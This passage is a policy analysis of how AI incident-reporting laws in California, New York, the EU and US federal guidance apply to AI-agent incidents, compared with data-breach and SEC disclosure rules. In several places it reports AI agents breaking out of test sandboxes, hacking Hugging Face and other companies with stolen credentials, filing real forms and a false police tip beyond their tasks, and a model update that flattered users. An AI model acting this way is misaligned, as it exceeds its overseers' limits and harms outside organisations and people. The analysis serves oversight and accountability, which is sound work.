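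OpenAI eventually published far more than a report under California's SB 53 would have contained. Arnold and Llerena listed the questions that outsiders wanted answered in July, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how OpenAI detected the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. Even a complete and on-time SB 53 report would not have had to answer any of these questions, but OpenAI and METR had answered most of them at least partly by the end of August.

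### The European duty to report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" without undue delay. Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026.

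The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This threshold is lower than California's, because one death is enough and nobody has to prove deception or an increased risk of catastrophe. But the definition still depends on harm, so an escape that damaged nothing would not qualify.

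The Code of Practice explains the Act's requirements in more detail. The Commission published it in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act but can propose its own way of doing so.

Signatories must send an initial report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Separating notice from explanation in this way would have helped in the Medicare case.

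The Code also requires much more detailed reports than California does. Signatories must describe the chain of events, the harm, the evidence that the model was involved, and what they have done about it. They must also provide a root-cause analysis that covers the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failures of the developer's safeguards. If a signatory doesn't yet have some of this information, it must say so in its report. This resembles a rule allowing developers to report "cause unknown," but the Code does not require them to list the explanations they considered and the tests they ran.

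The Code is less clear about how deep this analysis must go. A developer could stop at the immediate technical cause, describing only the prompt, the output and the safeguard that failed. The phrase "factors that contributed" is broad enough to include a faulty reward in training or a manager's decision to ignore a warning, but the Code mentions neither. In the Hugging Face case, those were the parts of the explanation that mattered most for preventing a repeat.

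EU officials must protect companies' trade secrets and other confidential information. The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but it has no equivalent rule for incident reports. So a European regulator may hold a full causal analysis of an incident while another developer, in Europe or elsewhere, repeats the same mistake.

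The table shows the main differences. Illinois's law uses the same trigger as California's and New York's, and it also does not require root-cause analysis.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | For signatories, alongside the Act |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident, with a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
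| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay | First report in 2 to 15 days; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Same as the Act |
| Root-cause analysis | No | No | Not expressly | Yes |
| Published account of the incident | No | No | No | No |
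| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own |

### Was it a serious incident under EU law?

Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and there is no report of serious harm to anyone's health. The platform recovered, so it would be hard to show an irreversible disruption even if Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure.

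The other two outcomes are more plausible. The agents used other people's login credentials and copied private code repositories. If they also obtained personal data about people in the EU, that could have breached data-protection obligations, which protect a fundamental right. Copying private code could also count as serious harm to property, although the owners still have the code. Both arguments depend on facts about the data and its owners that OpenAI and Hugging Face have not fully published.

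The case is much easier under the Code, which sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model and lists cyberattacks among them. The attack on Hugging Face's servers appears to qualify. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. If OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on July 19, the five-day limit would have expired on July 24, three days after its public admission.

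Herbosch notes that OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. California's law apparently didn't require a report, even though OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Reporting to the AI Office doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted a legal duty in Europe, since a company may report to a regulator as a precaution. But a rule with unclear limits can still be useful if the companies it might cover would rather report than risk a fine.

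### The dispute about tests before release

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test. The Act does not cover research, testing or development of an AI model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Almost all the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so OpenAI can argue that nearly the whole incident was exempt.

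One reply is that the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and removing a public model's safeguards for a test does not take it off the market. Another, weaker reply is that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions." OpenAI intended to test its agents in a sandbox, and the drafters may not have meant this exclusion to cover a test that reaches the real world by accident.

The third reply is that providers also have a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory could let the Commission act even if the attack itself was not a reportable serious incident. The Commission would still have to overcome the research exemption,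 because the assessment concerned a research activity.

The answer matters beyond this case because Anthropic's and Google's intrusions also happened during tests, and the agents that caused most of the damage in 2026 were often running with fewer safeguards than customers get. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first users of their own most capable models, and to run them with fewer restrictions than public versions. Exempting everything before release would therefore exclude many of the incidents that regulators most need to know about. The exemption is useful because researchers need to be able to run risky experiments without filing paperwork for each one. That is a reason to exempt experiments that stay inside the laboratory, but a poor reason to exempt an attack on another company.

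### What the Commission has done

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, news broke that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks. The German news agency dpa-AFX, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), described the questioning as a demand for information after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems.

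Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation, and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the AI Office, a regulator with legal powers, sent the requests after finding that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. By then, the two companies had already published some of the most detailed incident reports in the industry.

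On December 6, Stanciuc reported that a Commission spokesperson had said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) both called this an investigation. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January, and said the Commission wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organizations in the EU.

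These requests have an important advantage over the state laws because the AI Office can read an explanation, notice what is missing and ask about it, whereas California's reporting form is fixed in advance. The office could ask OpenAI, for instance, why staff who saw the message board in May did not pass on the warning. A company can be fined for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request. But the public has seen neither the questions nor the answers, so nobody outside the Commission and the two companies can judge whether the process has produced a better account of the causes.

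The Commission's requests may also discourage other companies from being open. Reports of the requests name only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed the most, although Google had confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies. Arnold and Llerena had predicted that under a largely voluntary system, companies that offer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The Commission may have had other reasons for its choice, and it may have contacted Google without anyone reporting it. But rivals would probably notice the pattern when deciding whether to publish their next incident.

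### The White House's demand

The US federal government has no equivalent statute, but in October 2026 it began to act as though developers had a duty to report incidents. On October 9, the day Anthropic published its account of the visa applications and other unintended actions, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force told all developers to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and to repair any harm. They said this process "is not optional" in a statement to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

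In one way, this demand went further than any of the laws. The task force said it expected Anthropic to provide "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public." If "full transparency" includes causes, this comes close to demanding root-cause disclosure. But the statement did not define an incident, set a deadline in days, list what a disclosure should contain, or identify a legal basis or a penalty. A company could not reliably tell from it whether it must disclose that a model submitted a false police tip, or whether two weeks after discovery is "immediate."

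President Trump created the task force in late September and signed an accord with the leading developers. He called the accord "morally binding," but it is not legally binding. The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

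### Federal guidance with a wider definition

The day after that meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described them as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for sandboxes during AI tests. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that they focus particularly on models that have not yet been released or are running with reduced safeguards. EU law may exempt these same models.

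The Hugging Face attack clearly meets the agencies' definition of a control incident. Nobody instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face, their actions were significant, and they broke out of both the sandbox and the limits of the task. The definition doesn't require injury, deception or evidence of catastrophic risk, and it explicitly includes incidents during development and testing. Anthropic's visa applications would probably qualify too, because the model exceeded an implicit limit on its task by submitting a real form.

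Several of the practices cover things that went wrong at OpenAI. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to restrict communication between agents to intended channels, route any necessary network access through a monitored gateway, and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. They also advise developers to set severity scores for incidents in advance, which might have made it harder for OpenAI's staff to dismiss the message board in May. The practices for responding to an incident include analyzing its root cause, notifying affected parties and the government, and sharing information with the public.

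The guidance therefore covers nearly everything that the state laws leave out, but developers can ignore it without penalty. It may become more important if courts or insurers start treating it as the standard of reasonable care, or if legislators borrow its definitions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists next steps that include updating NIST's general incident-response guidelines and working on information sharing.

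At a November 12 meeting, White House task force officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability over cyber incidents for at least 12 months so that developers would report more, according to Eastland (2026) in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. An unnamed official told Eastland that existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information. Only a month earlier, the same task force had warned that it would not tolerate delay or a failure to take responsibility.

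This recommendation to federal agencies is an informal and incomplete safe harbor. It does not bind state attorneys general, foreign regulators or people who sue for damages. It is also aimed at reports to the government, so a developer that gives the public a candid account of its mistakes would gain little from it. A company following the White House's advice in November could reasonably conclude that it was safest to tell the federal government everything and the public as little as possible.

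## What data breach notification laws changed

The AI reporting laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but the first data breach notification law took effect in 2003. Data breach notification laws require organizations to tell people when an outsider has obtained their personal data. Like a law on AI incidents, they force a company to admit an embarrassing failure that it might otherwise have kept secret. Researchers have had time to study what happened afterward to crime, computer security, share prices and lawsuits.

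### A duty to notify, but not to explain

California enacted the first data breach notification law in September 2002. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) recounts that while the bill was before the legislature, hackers broke into a state data center that held information about the legislators, and its managers did not disclose the breach for two months. Lawmakers then passed the bill with no votes against it. The law required companies doing business in California to promptly tell residents if an unauthorized person had acquired their personal data, and it let customers sue companies that did not. *Analysis of Data Breach Laws* (Hayes, 2020) reports that all 50 states had a similar law by the end of 2018.

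The law that applies depends on where the affected person lives, so an Oregon retailer that loses Californians' data has to follow California's rules. Some states require a notice whenever someone has acquired the data, while others require one only if harm is likely. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026), a nonprofit that tracks breaches, found that only 20 states set a deadline for notice in days. Most of the others use phrases like "without unreasonable delay." California did too until 2025, when it enacted a 30-day limit.

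Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, an organization must report a breach to its national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high. The report covers the nature of the breach, roughly how many people it affects, the likely consequences and the organization's response. The organization can send these details in stages, and nobody has to publish them.

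Most of these laws require companies to give notice of a breach but not to explain its root cause. According to Snell & Wilmer's *Data Breach Map*, a law firm's guide to the state rules, a notice in Arizona must give the approximate date of the breach, the kind of information involved, and contact details for credit agencies and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A company can provide all of this without revealing whether a thief stole a laptop or an engineer left a database open. Massachusetts even forbids companies from describing the nature of the breach in their letters to residents.

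No group of states made companies publish root causes, so researchers can't compare such states with the rest. The studies can therefore show whether requiring notice changes what companies and victims do, but not whether requiring an explanation would change more, which limits what they can prove about AI.

### Did fewer people suffer identity theft?

Legislators hoped the laws would reduce identity theft in two ways. People who received a notice could protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and companies would invest in security to avoid having to send one.

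The best-known study, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), found that adopting a law modestly reduced identity theft, by 6.1 percent. It used identity theft complaints that consumers in all 50 states made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. A difference-in-differences analysis compared states with and without a law, controlling for factors such as income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. An earlier version of the study estimated a reduction of 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent, worth about $87 million a year.

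The estimate is not very stable. When the earlier version measured thefts per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the reduction was about 4 percent and only marginally significant. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that a still earlier version, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of 2 percent. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, because publicity about a new law may lead more victims to complain. Romanosky and colleagues tried to adjust for this by counting newspaper articles that mentioned identity theft, and their result held.

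Many people did nothing when they received a notice. Romanosky and colleagues cite an FTC survey in which 44 percent of identity theft victims had ignored breach notification letters. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 percent of 163,000 consumers used the free credit monitoring the company offered.

Later studies found less benefit. Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, examined identity theft from 2005 to 2017 with a statistical model that gives each state its own baseline but assumes the baselines are fairly similar. They estimated that adopting a law reduced identity theft by 2.5 percent, give or take 3 points, so the true effect could be zero. They argue that this is more impressive than it looks, because a survey attributed only 11 percent of identity theft to data breaches. If the laws affected only that part, they would have reduced it by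 about 23 percent. But the uncertainty grows proportionally, so the true effect on that part could be anything from a 5 percent increase to a 50 percent reduction.

The same arithmetic is a useful check on the earlier study. If breaches cause 11 percent of identity theft, a 6.1 percent reduction in total identity theft means the laws prevented more than half of the thefts that breaches cause, which is hard to believe when so many people ignored their letters. If breaches cause 35 percent, the highest share that Romanosky and colleagues mention, the laws prevented about 17 percent of those thefts, which is more plausible.

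Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also found a significant reduction in identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but no significant reduction over the whole period from 2005 to 2019. The laws may have reduced identity theft at first, then become less effective as people got used to the notification letters. The early result may also have been an accident of which years researchers studied first.

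### Did companies improve their security?

The laws' effect on companies matters more for AI than their effect on consumers, because the main purpose of disclosing an incident's root cause is to prevent a repeat.

Vaaler and Greenwood used Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's database of more than 9,000 breaches to compare states before and after they adopted a breach notification law. They found no significant change in the number of breaches or the number of records exposed, even in states that let victims sue over late notices.

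Their description of these results as "precisely estimated nulls," meaning that the data rule out any effect large enough to matter, is too strong. They estimate that the laws reduced the number of breaches by about 4 percent, but their standard error is also consistent with a 24 percent reduction or a 21 percent increase. For exposed records, they treat any effect smaller than 36 percent of a standard deviation as negligible. Because the number of records varies so widely, a law could cut it by 80 percent and still count as having no meaningful effect. Their study is good evidence that the laws did not transform data security, but it cannot rule out a moderate improvement.

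*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, a study of individual firms, reached the opposite conclusion. It compared firms as their states adopted laws at different times, and found that they had significantly fewer breaches afterward. Firms subject to a law were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls, which could explain the drop. Researchers can count only the breaches that are disclosed or discovered, and notification laws increase that share, so this bias should make any reduction look smaller.

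Because companies can hide breaches, Murciano-Goroff instead measured the age of their web server software, which they cannot easily hide. Servers usually report their software version to visitors, and the Internet Archive has saved these reports for years. To test California's law, he compared companies based there with companies elsewhere. He included only businesses with mostly local customers, such as restaurants and nursing homes, so that the companies outside California would have few Californian customers.

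The law led Californian companies that used Apache, the most popular server software, to run versions that were 1.7 to 2.7 percent newer. The lower figure is about 10 days. The effect was larger for companies with more than 250 employees, whose software was 6.6 to 7.9 percent newer, or up to a month and a half. He found no significant effect for Microsoft's servers, but those servers report only major versions, so he could not see small updates.

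Ten days is a small change. His data also show that companies with older software were more likely to suffer a publicly reported hack, but the relationship is weak. A 1.7 percent reduction in the software's age would correspond to only about a 0.3 percent reduction in the odds of such a hack. However, server software is just one part of security, and companies may have improved other parts more.

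Some companies responded to the details of the laws instead of their purpose. Many states don't require a notice if the lost data was encrypted. According to Murciano-Goroff, an earlier study by Miller and Tucker found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states with this exemption. Encryption protects patients if someone steals a laptop, but the finding also shows that companies will invest in measures that excuse them from disclosing. Others set money aside in case of a breach. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that companies held more cash after their states adopted a law, and that those that suffered breaches reduced their investment.

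The incentive to prevent breaches may have been too weak. Romanosky and colleagues give the example of the retailer TJ Maxx, which reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records. A year later, its quarterly profits were up 47 percent.

### Choosing a busy day

Laws that make companies announce bad news usually leave them some choice about when. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz studied announcements of US data breaches from 2008 to 2018, using *The Wall Street Journal* to measure how much business news there was each day. They found that companies tended to announce breaches on busy news days, and that their share prices fell less when they did. Schuetz estimates that this timing reduced the median loss in a company's market value from $347 million to $85 million, according to *Firms time announcements of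 data breaches to bury the bad news* (2022).

The study's evidence of intent is a pattern, since companies rarely admit that they chose a date to avoid attention. Companies also seem to manage the news in other ways. *Strategic news bundling and privacy breach disclosures*, which covers 2005 to 2014, found that a company's share price fell by an average of 0.27 percent when news of a breach broke. Companies also released more good news than usual that day, and each extra positive report could raise the share price by 0.47 percent, more than offsetting the drop.

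Foerderer told the Technical University of Munich (2022) that longer deadlines give companies more room to plan their announcements, and the researchers recommend leaving as little room as possible. The inference is sensible, but their study did not compare short deadlines with long ones.

The other studies also don't test whether a fixed deadline leads companies to notify people sooner. A good test would compare delays before and after a state replaced "without unreasonable delay" with a number of days. Researchers could do this with California's new 30-day limit, provided they measure the delay from the breach as well as from its discovery. Otherwise, a deadline that starts at discovery could look successful even if companies took longer to discover breaches.

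### Did the laws make companies more honest?

*The unintended cost of data breach notification laws* (Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg, 2024) found evidence that the laws made managers less open in general. Companies' risk of a stock price crash rose as states adopted the laws. Financial researchers often treat a crash as a sign that managers had been withholding bad news until they no longer could. The study concludes that managers appeared to hold back bad news because they feared that the market would overreact when they had to disclose a breach.

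The study's evidence of secrecy is indirect because it comes from share prices. The law could also have raised the risk of a crash without any hoarding, by forcing companies to announce breaches they used to hide. But if the average breach lowers a share price by only 0.27 percent, breaches alone are unlikely to explain many crashes. Hoarding is therefore a reasonable explanation, though far from proven.

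The notices were often uninformative, and a company can obey a notification law while telling its customers little they can use. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2007 study which found that very few letters told consumers what data the company had lost or whom to contact for help. Bisogni's *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws* argued for stricter rules on what a notice must contain, so that companies could not play down the risk.

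### More reports when the public cannot see them

Europe's system seems to produce far more reports than the American one. Bisogni and Asghari calculate that reported breaches in Ireland roughly doubled after the GDPR took effect. In 2018, the Dutch authority received 20,881 reports, while a leading American database recorded 1,244 breaches in the United States, which has about 25 times as many companies with employees as the Netherlands.

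They attribute this partly to confidentiality. European authorities generally don't publish breach reports, so a company risks little embarrassment by filing one and may report even doubtful cases to be safe. American laws rely more on public shame, which gives companies a reason to decide that an incident doesn't have to be reported.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. The Dutch figure counts every report to a regulator, while the American one counts only breaches that became public. Many American states also don't require a report if few people are affected or harm is unlikely. The GDPR introduced much larger fines along with its reporting duty, so confidentiality may not be the main reason for the increase. Still, the Irish and Dutch figures make it hard to argue that companies will refuse to report without a promise of immunity, since European regulators can fine companies that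 report.

Confidentiality can also limit what outsiders learn about breaches. Bisogni and Asghari found that the number of known breaches in an American state rose by about 28 percent when its attorney general published the notices. This is unsurprising, because publishing notices adds breaches to the databases that researchers use. It also means that outsiders in Europe, where authorities receive many more reports, may learn less from each one.

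### Which breaches end in court

Companies often worry that admitting a breach will get them sued. *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) tested this using the court records of more than 230 federal lawsuits from 2000 to 2010. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times as high when people had suffered financial harm, and one-sixth as high when the company offered free credit monitoring.

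If 4 percent of otherwise similar breaches led to a lawsuit, the figure would be about 13 percent for breaches that caused financial harm and about 0.7 percent for those after which the company offered free credit monitoring. Credit monitoring may not be what prevents the lawsuits, because companies that offer it may also handle breaches better in other ways. Companies also settled 30 percent more often when plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or when a court had allowed them to sue as a group.

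An early version of the study also found that breaches in which a company had wrongly disclosed or discarded data were twice as likely to lead to a lawsuit as hacks, according to IAPP's *Breach study on most likely to get sued* (2012). The researchers suggested that plaintiffs respond more to carelessness than to a failure to withstand an attack. This gives companies a reason to fear publishing a root cause in particular. A full explanation may reveal that an employee ignored a warning, when a bare notice would have let people assume that skilled hackers were responsible. Companies try to keep forensic reports on breaches away from plaintiffs for the same reason.

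Murciano-Goroff describes a 2016 study by Sullivan and Maniff which found that notification laws reduced identity theft more if they capped civil penalties. He suggests that a cap may make companies more willing to notify people promptly, but may also give them less reason to prevent breaches. This offers some support for a safe harbor that reduces penalties, although the caps did not depend on a company's candor.

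### Why the findings conflict

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) says it is far from settled whether these laws work, even after two decades. Some of the disagreement arises because the laws also change how many breaches become public. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and the public learns of 20. A new law reduces the total to 90 but raises the share that becomes public from 20 to 30 percent, so the public learns of 27. The law has prevented 10 breaches, but a researcher who counts known breaches will see a 35 percent increase. Vaaler and Greenwood note that 14 states began publishing information about breaches during their study period. They adjusted for national trends and tried other sources of data, but nobody can fully correct for breaches that remain secret.

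Another difficulty is that the laws also affected companies in states without one. From 2003, a national company had to notify its Californian customers of a breach, and many such companies probably notified their other customers too. Bisogni and Asghari point out that about a third of American companies were in states with a law by 2005, and 84 percent were by 2008. If companies in the comparison states had already changed their behavior, a study would underestimate the laws' effect.

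States also adopted their laws at different times, which can bias a difference-in-differences estimate if a law's effect changes over time. Suppose one state's law reduces identity theft at first, but the benefit wears off. If a neighboring state adopts its own law while theft in the first state is rising again, the neighbor's law will look better than it is. It will look worse than it is if the first law's benefit is still growing. Bisogni and Asghari rejected difference-in-differences for their own data partly because states had not been following parallel trends. When they tried it anyway, the estimated effect on reported breaches ranged from a 32 percent reduction to a 52 percent increase.

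*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) used synthetic control, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the law. Vaaler and Greenwood report that a working paper by Kesari found effects on identity theft ranging from significant reductions to significant increases.

Differences among the laws could explain this range. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* quotes Kesari's summary, which says that researchers have tended to treat the laws as all doing the same thing, although they differ in whom a company must notify, who can enforce the law and how likely harm must be before notice is required. But strictness alone does not seem to explain the results. Romanosky and colleagues found no extra benefit from laws that covered more organizations, had a lower threshold for notice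 and let victims sue.

### What carries over to AI incidents

The identity theft results are the least applicable to AI incidents. They depend on people receiving a letter and then protecting their bank accounts, and in many AI incidents there is no one to notify who could take a similar step. When an update made GPT-4o flatter people, OpenAI could not have written to a list of victims, because the update affected everyone who used the model and nobody could say whom it had harmed. A law triggered by harm to identifiable people would not cover that incident.

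When an AI agent breaks into another organization's computers, notifying that organization may help more than notifying consumers did. Services Australia had technical staff who could fix the hole in its Medicare portal, and the fix would have protected everyone whose data was on the server. So the weak results of consumer letters are a poor argument against requiring developers to notify the organizations their agents have attacked.

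The evidence on security supports modest expectations. Compulsory notices seem to have led some companies to appoint better-qualified executives, update their software and fix weak controls. The effect on software updates was strongest in larger companies, and most leading AI developers are large. But these companies already knew how to update a server, while an AI developer may not know how to stop a model from hacking its way around an obstacle. Embarrassment alone may therefore achieve less with AI developers, and publishing the cause of an incident may be more useful than only disclosing that it happened.

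The findings on timing probably apply best to AI developers, since any developer that can choose when to publish has a reason to pick a busy news day, when fewer people will notice. A short deadline for the first notice would limit this. For the later report on causes, the law could let a regulator set the publication date, so that the developer could not hold the worst details for such a day.

Exemptions would also influence AI developers, as they influenced the hospitals that encrypted their data. If a law exempted incidents during testing, developers would have a reason to classify more of their work as tests. If it exempted incidents that a monitor stopped within minutes, they would have a reason to build better monitors.

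According to the litigation study, people rarely sue over a breach that cost them nothing. They would have even less reason to sue over an agent that escaped from a test and harmed nobody. A developer could often explain such a near miss with little risk of a private lawsuit, though competitors might still learn from the explanation. The risk of a lawsuit is greatest when an incident has caused financial harm and the honest explanation is carelessness, so a law that relies on voluntary candor is most likely to fail in those cases.

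## What securities disclosure rules changed

Breach notification laws make companies warn the people whose data they have lost, and securities rules make public companies also warn their investors, who can respond by selling their shares. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted a disclosure rule specifically for cyberattacks. It is one of the few US rules that force a company to publish an account of a technical failure within days. The rule has covered Anthropic since the company went public in November 2026.

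### A deadline that starts with a decision

The SEC adopted the rule in a 3–2 vote, and it took effect in December 2023, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. According to another JD Supra article, the agency argued that the existing rules were not "yielding consistent and informative disclosure."

The SEC now requires public companies to report material cybersecurity incidents under a new heading, Item 1.05, on Form 8-K, the notice they use for major news between regular financial reports. A company has four business days to file, starting when it decides that the incident is material, according to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023). It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay," but there is no fixed deadline. A company that discovers an intrusion on Monday, March 2, and concludes on Friday, March 20, that it is material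 can file as late as Thursday, March 26, more than three weeks after the discovery.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) traces the test of materiality to two Supreme Court cases. Under the first, *TSC v. Northway*, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under the second, *Basic v. Levinson*, the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so even a small chance of an enormous loss can be material.

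The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies*. If the company lacks any of these details, it must say so in the filing and send an amendment within four business days of getting the information, the National Law Review notes.

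A company can postpone a filing only by persuading the US attorney general that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. AT&T did this in 2024, after hackers took call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. It learned of the theft on April 19, the Justice Department approved two delays, and the public found out on July 12.

Banking groups asked the SEC in May 2025 to repeal the incident-reporting requirement, but Merken and Scarcella still described it as current law in September 2026. The SEC has been cutting back other disclosure duties. In November 2026, it proposed the largest overhaul of its executive pay disclosure rules since 2006, aiming to reduce the burden on companies, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

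### Impact instead of cause

The SEC first proposed requiring companies to disclose more about the incident itself. According to JD Supra, commenters objected that granular detail about how an attack occurred could make it worse, so the agency narrowed the final rule to focus on the incident's impact. Companies also don't have to disclose technical details about their planned response, systems or vulnerabilities that would hinder the repair.

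This exemption is reasonable while a vulnerability remains open, but the rule doesn't require the company to publish the cause after it fixes the vulnerability. The duty to amend covers only information the company had to disclose in the first place, which doesn't include the cause unless it is a material part of the incident's "nature."

Under the SEC rule, UnitedHealth disclosed a cyberattack quickly, but the public learned the root cause from a congressional hearing. In February 2024, hackers crippled Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes medical claims for much of the United States. UnitedHealth filed an 8-K the day after it found the intrusion and blamed a suspected "nation-state associated" attacker, but the attacker was a criminal ransomware gang. More than two months later, UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the gang had gotten in through a remote-access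 portal that lacked multifactor authentication, the second login step that many people use for their email.

Microsoft did better a month earlier, when it reported that Russian state hackers had read some of its executives' emails. It explained in a blog post that the hackers had guessed the password of an old test account. Other companies could then look for forgotten accounts of their own. The SEC rule made Microsoft consider quickly whether to announce the attack, but it explained the cause voluntarily.

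### What companies put in their filings

The law firm Paul Hastings examined 75 filings that 48 companies made in about the first year of the rule. Fewer than 10 percent described a material impact, although the rule exists to inform investors of such impacts. About 42 percent of the companies filed more than once.

One explanation is that companies filed early, before they knew how bad the damage was. Microsoft, for example, wrote that the email intrusion had not materially affected its operations and that it had not yet determined whether the intrusion was likely to affect its finances. Early filing informed investors sooner, but an investor reading a filing under Item 1.05 could not tell whether the company considered the incident serious or was just being careful.

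In May 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that oversees company filings, urged companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material, and to announce others under Item 8.01, a voluntary heading for any news a company thinks investors might want. Many companies then moved to Item 8.01. This made Item 1.05 filings more meaningful, but it also let companies announce incidents early and get credit for openness while avoiding both the list of required contents and the duty to amend. Counting only Item 1.05 filings after May 2024 therefore underestimates how many incidents companies announced.

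Strauss and colleagues write that the rule, combined with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked," and that companies now disclose incidents sooner and in a more comparable way. They may be right, but they do not compare delays before and after the rule. Such a comparison is difficult because the four-day filing deadline starts only when a company decides that an incident is material, which can take months.

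Criminals can also use a disclosure duty to put pressure on their victims. In November 2023, a ransomware gang filed a complaint with the SEC against MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, for failing to report the attack within four days. The complaint had no legal basis because the rule had not yet taken effect. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* warns security teams to prepare for escalated or copycat attacks after they disclose an incident. Similarly, a detailed account of how an AI agent escaped its sandbox could help a person or another agent repeat the escape.

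### Penalties for half an answer

In October 2024, the SEC fined four technology companies for misleading investors about a hack. Russian intelligence had planted malicious code in Orion, network software made by SolarWinds, and used it to break into the networks of many SolarWinds customers in 2020, including these four. The four companies settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

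| Company | Penalty | What it told investors | What it left out |
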